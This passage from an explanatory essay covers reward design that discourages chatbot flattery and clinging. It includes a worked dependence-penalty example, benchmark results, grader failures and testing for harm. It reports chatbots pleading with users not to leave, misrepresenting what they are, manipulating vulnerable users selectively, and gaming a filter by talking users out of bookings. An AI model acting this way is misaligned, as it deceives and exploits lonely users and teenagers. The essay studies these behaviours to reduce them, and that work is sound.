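Ratings collected weeks later would correct for novelty, such as the early appeal of warm chatbots, which faded in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. After a month, a company could ask a random sample of users whether the chatbot had helped them and whether they wished they had used it less. The answers would reveal little about any single reply, so they are better suited to choosing between versions of the chatbot.

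The company would have to survey people who had left as well as those who stayed. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are still active after a month and 80% of them are satisfied, but only 30% of the 300 who left are. A survey inside the app would find 80% satisfaction, although the figure for all 1,000 users is 65%. Collecting ratings later might also fail to reduce flattery, because people in the three-week American trial felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot.

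### A penalty for encouraging dependence

A more direct approach is to subtract points from replies that encourage dependence:

reward = immediate approval − w × dependence score

Here the dependence score is a grader's estimate, from 0 to 10, of how strongly a reply encourages the user to rely on the chatbot. It describes the reply and doesn't measure whether the user is dependent. Suppose a boy tells a companion chatbot at 11 p.m. that he has to sleep, but that nobody else understands him. The chatbot could send one of three replies:

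- Clinging: "Nobody gets you like I do. Stay five more minutes?" (approval 9, dependence 6)
- Supportive: "I'm glad talking helped. Is there anyone you could tell tomorrow? Sleep well." (approval 7, dependence 1)
- Cold: "I am a computer program. Goodbye." (approval 3, dependence 0)

| Weight w | Clinging | Supportive | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **9** | 7 | 3 |
| 0.2 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 3 |
| 0.4 | **6.6** | **6.6** | 3 |
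| 0.6 | 5.4 | **6.4** | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | **6** | 3 |
| 5 | −21 | 2 | **3** |

The clinging reply scores highest when w is below 0.4, the point where 9 − 6w equals 7 − w. The supportive reply scores highest between 0.4 and 4, and the cold reply does above 4. A company that sets the weight too high therefore gets a chatbot that leaves a lonely boy without support to avoid any risk of attachment.

The company sets the weight, and it may earn more from the clinging reply. It would make more sense for a regulator to limit the result than to fix the weight, for example by allowing the chatbot to plead with users to stay after at most one goodbye in a hundred. If the regulator required a weight of 0.6, a company could still comply while halving the penalty, by scoring dependence from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. Adults could reasonably have some say over the warmth of their own chatbot. But someone who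 struggles to stop might well choose a weight of zero, so the company should keep some protections, such as the ban on pleading, out of the user's control.

The supportive reply in the example is still warm, so a penalty need not take away what users like about warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues also found that people liked moderate warmth best and did not rate warm versions as more helpful. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, scores substantive support, such as knowing when to challenge someone, separately from displays of warmth. Models made for role play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. That ranking reflects the benchmark's own standard of good support, and users may still prefer the immersive models. If only one company adopted the penalty, it could lose customers to a rival with a more flattering chatbot, which is a reason to apply the rule to all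 companies.

### Tests of clinging and flattery

Any such penalty needs a grader that recognizes the behaviour, and researchers have already built several tests that use one. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts meant to provoke manipulative behaviour, including attempts to retain users. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 emotional messages modelled on Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from messages real people sent to ChatGPT. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) and *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), other language models play the user over several turns.

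| Test | Behaviour | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues, user retention | Fostering friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 14, from 2024 or earlier | Present in 77% of replies on average, from 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
| Kaffee and colleagues | Encouraging companionship or setting boundaries | 4, from 2025 or earlier | Encouragement more common in every model |
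| Huang and colleagues | Nine behaviours, including flattery and hooks that prolong use | 26, up to September 2026 | Present in 13.8% (Grok-4.7) to 67.3% (Grok-3) of checks |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Inviting the user to continue or return | 10, from 2026 | Absent from only 1.7% of conversations |
| Singh and colleagues | Going along with a user's growing attachment | 8, available in April 2026 | Six models did so significantly more than in control conversations |

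The percentages aren't comparable across rows, and none is a rate for everyday use. Huang and colleagues kept only checks that at least one older model had failed. The 1.7% is one conversation in 60, and the criterion is so broad that an ordinary offer of further help might fail it.

Changes over time within one test are more informative. The lowest violation rate in Huang and colleagues' test fell from 27.2% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to 13.8% for Grok-4.7 in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28.6%, only slightly better than the 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The test's opening messages had been public since May, so companies could have trained on them, but Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on longer conversations the researchers had kept private. In CoMPASS, models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies.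 Both results suggest that a company's training choices strongly affect these behaviours.

The graders are the main weakness in this evidence. Two human annotators agreed about hooks that prolong use in 19 of 20 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, the main grader, matched human judgements in 33 of 40 comparisons, but GPT-5.4 matched them in only 23, barely better than chance. Rewording a user's message without changing its meaning also reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, either because the reply changed or because the grader judged it differently.

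Singh and colleagues found that their two graders ranked all the conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.80, but the graders' scores led to conflicting conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, including seven where the effects went in opposite directions. Much of the 0.80 came from large differences between models. Among conversations with the same model, the average correlation was 0.47. The lower figure matters more for training, because training uses the grader to choose between replies from a single model.

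Random grading errors mainly slow training down, but consistent errors are worse. If the grader in the earlier example scored the clinging reply's dependence at 3 instead of 6, that reply would beat the supportive one by 7.2 to 6.4 at w = 0.6. Training would then favour whatever kinds of clinging the grader missed. Williams and colleagues saw this when they filtered out lies about bookings and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. Companies should therefore use several graders from different developers and have people regularly read the highest-scoring replies.

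Questionnaires that measure users' dependence are even less suitable as a reward. They are poorly validated, and a high score may partly reflect comfort the person needs. It is safer to penalize specific behaviours, such as making a user feel guilty for leaving, and to use questionnaires only to check whether a new version seems to leave people worse off.

### Training a chatbot to accept a goodbye

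Accepting a goodbye is the easiest behaviour to train because a goodbye is usually easy to recognize. In randomized experiments, manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people in conversations. A company could write a few thousand examples in which the user says goodbye and the preferred reply is short, kind and free of new questions. It could add examples in which the user has clearly got what they came for, though the grader would have to guess more often.

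The reward should depend on how the chatbot responds after the user signals that they are leaving. Rewarding the end of a conversation directly might teach the chatbot to end conversations early, much as the versions Meta trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye too often. The training examples must also include people in danger, such as someone who has just written about suicide and then says "goodbye, thanks for everything." The chatbot needs to ask that person whether they are safe.

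This limit is also easy to test. If a company sends a new version 1,000 varied goodbyes and none draws a plea, a guilt trip or a teasing hint, the true rate of such replies to similar goodbyes is very probably below 0.3%. Some of the goodbyes should come late in long, affectionate conversations, because models violated more of Huang and colleagues' requirements in conversations that went beyond the opening message.

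### Adolescents and signs of compulsive use

The evidence that current models treat adolescents worse is thin. The ten models that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested did slightly better overall with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults, but worse on emotional dependence, where the share of conversations with the desirable behaviours fell from 66.7% with adults to 58.9% with teenagers. Judging by the study's design, that is a drop from 60 to 53 out of 90 conversations, which could easily be due to chance. A better reason for caution is that adolescents tended to prefer the warmer chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study.

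Compulsive use is harder to detect. Anthropic, in a study of conversations with its chatbot Claude, graded attachment and dependency from none to severe, so that asking "should I send this now?" counts for much less than handing over every decision. The Decoder reports that the study found reliance or dependency in about one in 2,500 interactions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million interactions:

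- 400 show dependency, and the detector flags 360 of them.
- 999,600 do not, and it flags 9,996 of them.

Only about 3.5% of the flags on a general assistant would be correct, compared with about 65% on a companion app where one interaction in 50 showed dependency. A general assistant should therefore respond to a flag only in ways that do no harm if the flag is wrong, such as dropping its follow-up questions. Locking accounts would wrongly shut out nearly 30 people for every one it was meant to protect.

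Telling the chatbot who is vulnerable can also backfire. Williams and colleagues' chatbots manipulated users selectively, based on such clues. If a company gives the model a signal that a user is 14 or can't stop using the chatbot, it should also exclude that user's thumbs and heart ratings from training, so that training doesn't reward the model for exploiting the signal.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate safety boundaries more consistently to users under 18 than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Better content boundaries alone would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to keep chatting.

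### Why short product tests miss harm

Companies usually test new versions for days or weeks. Suppose a new version raises the share of users with a serious problem from 3% to 4%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of users needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300

A large chatbot company could find 10,600 users within minutes, but it would have to follow them until the harm appeared. If the extra cases built up evenly over six months, the difference after one week would be 0.04 percentage points, and a test would need about 3.1 million people per group to detect it. A one-week test could easily detect a rise in engagement, so the company would see that benefit long before it saw any harm to users.

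Imperfect measurement increases the required sample size further. With the questionnaire from the earlier screening example (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity), the two groups would appear to have rates of 7.55% and 8.4%, and detecting that smaller gap would take about 16,000 people per group. Dropout also increases the number of people a study must recruit. Even without measurement error, a study would need to recruit about 14,300 people per group if only 37% answered again about a year later, as happened with the chatbot users in *Living with AI Companions*. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start also tended to do so at follow-up, so habits that a new version encourages early on might persist.

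The practical solution is for the company to keep a random group of users on the old version for at least six months and ask both groups about sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down. It should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the new version, since continuing the experiment after clear signs of harm would be unethical. If a change affects a hundred million people, a rise of one percentage point in the share who have a serious problem means a million more people.

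### What developers say and what outsiders can check

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success. It also said that after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, it changed how it uses feedback and began improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It didn't say how much weight it now gives users' ratings or how it measures long-term usefulness.

OpenAI has been more specific about emotional reliance. It added a safety evaluation that uses a language model to check whether ChatGPT's replies break its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts reduced by 65–80% the share of responses that fell short of the company's standards. That figure covers conversations about mental and emotional distress in general. It is also a relative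 reduction, so the share could have fallen from 10% to between 2% and 3.5%, or from 1% to between 0.2% and 0.35%.

Anthropic states its aims in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds real value to their lives and not out of compulsion. Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

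The reflection test is a better standard than approval or retention, but it is hard to quantify. Anthropic also concedes in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models but not fully to some specialized ones. Anthropic says it measures sycophancy as one check for such mismatches. In Huang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided deference (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) better than any other model, but its overall violation rate was about twice Grok-4.7's.

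Outsiders can test a chatbot's behavior after every update by sending it goodbyes, flattering claims and lonely messages, but they can't tell from its replies how the company trained it, because different rewards can produce similar replies. To verify the first three limits, they would need to see the rewards and their weights, the sources of the ratings, and the records of why the company chose each version over the alternatives. The independent audits that Adam's Law requires would be a natural place to examine these.
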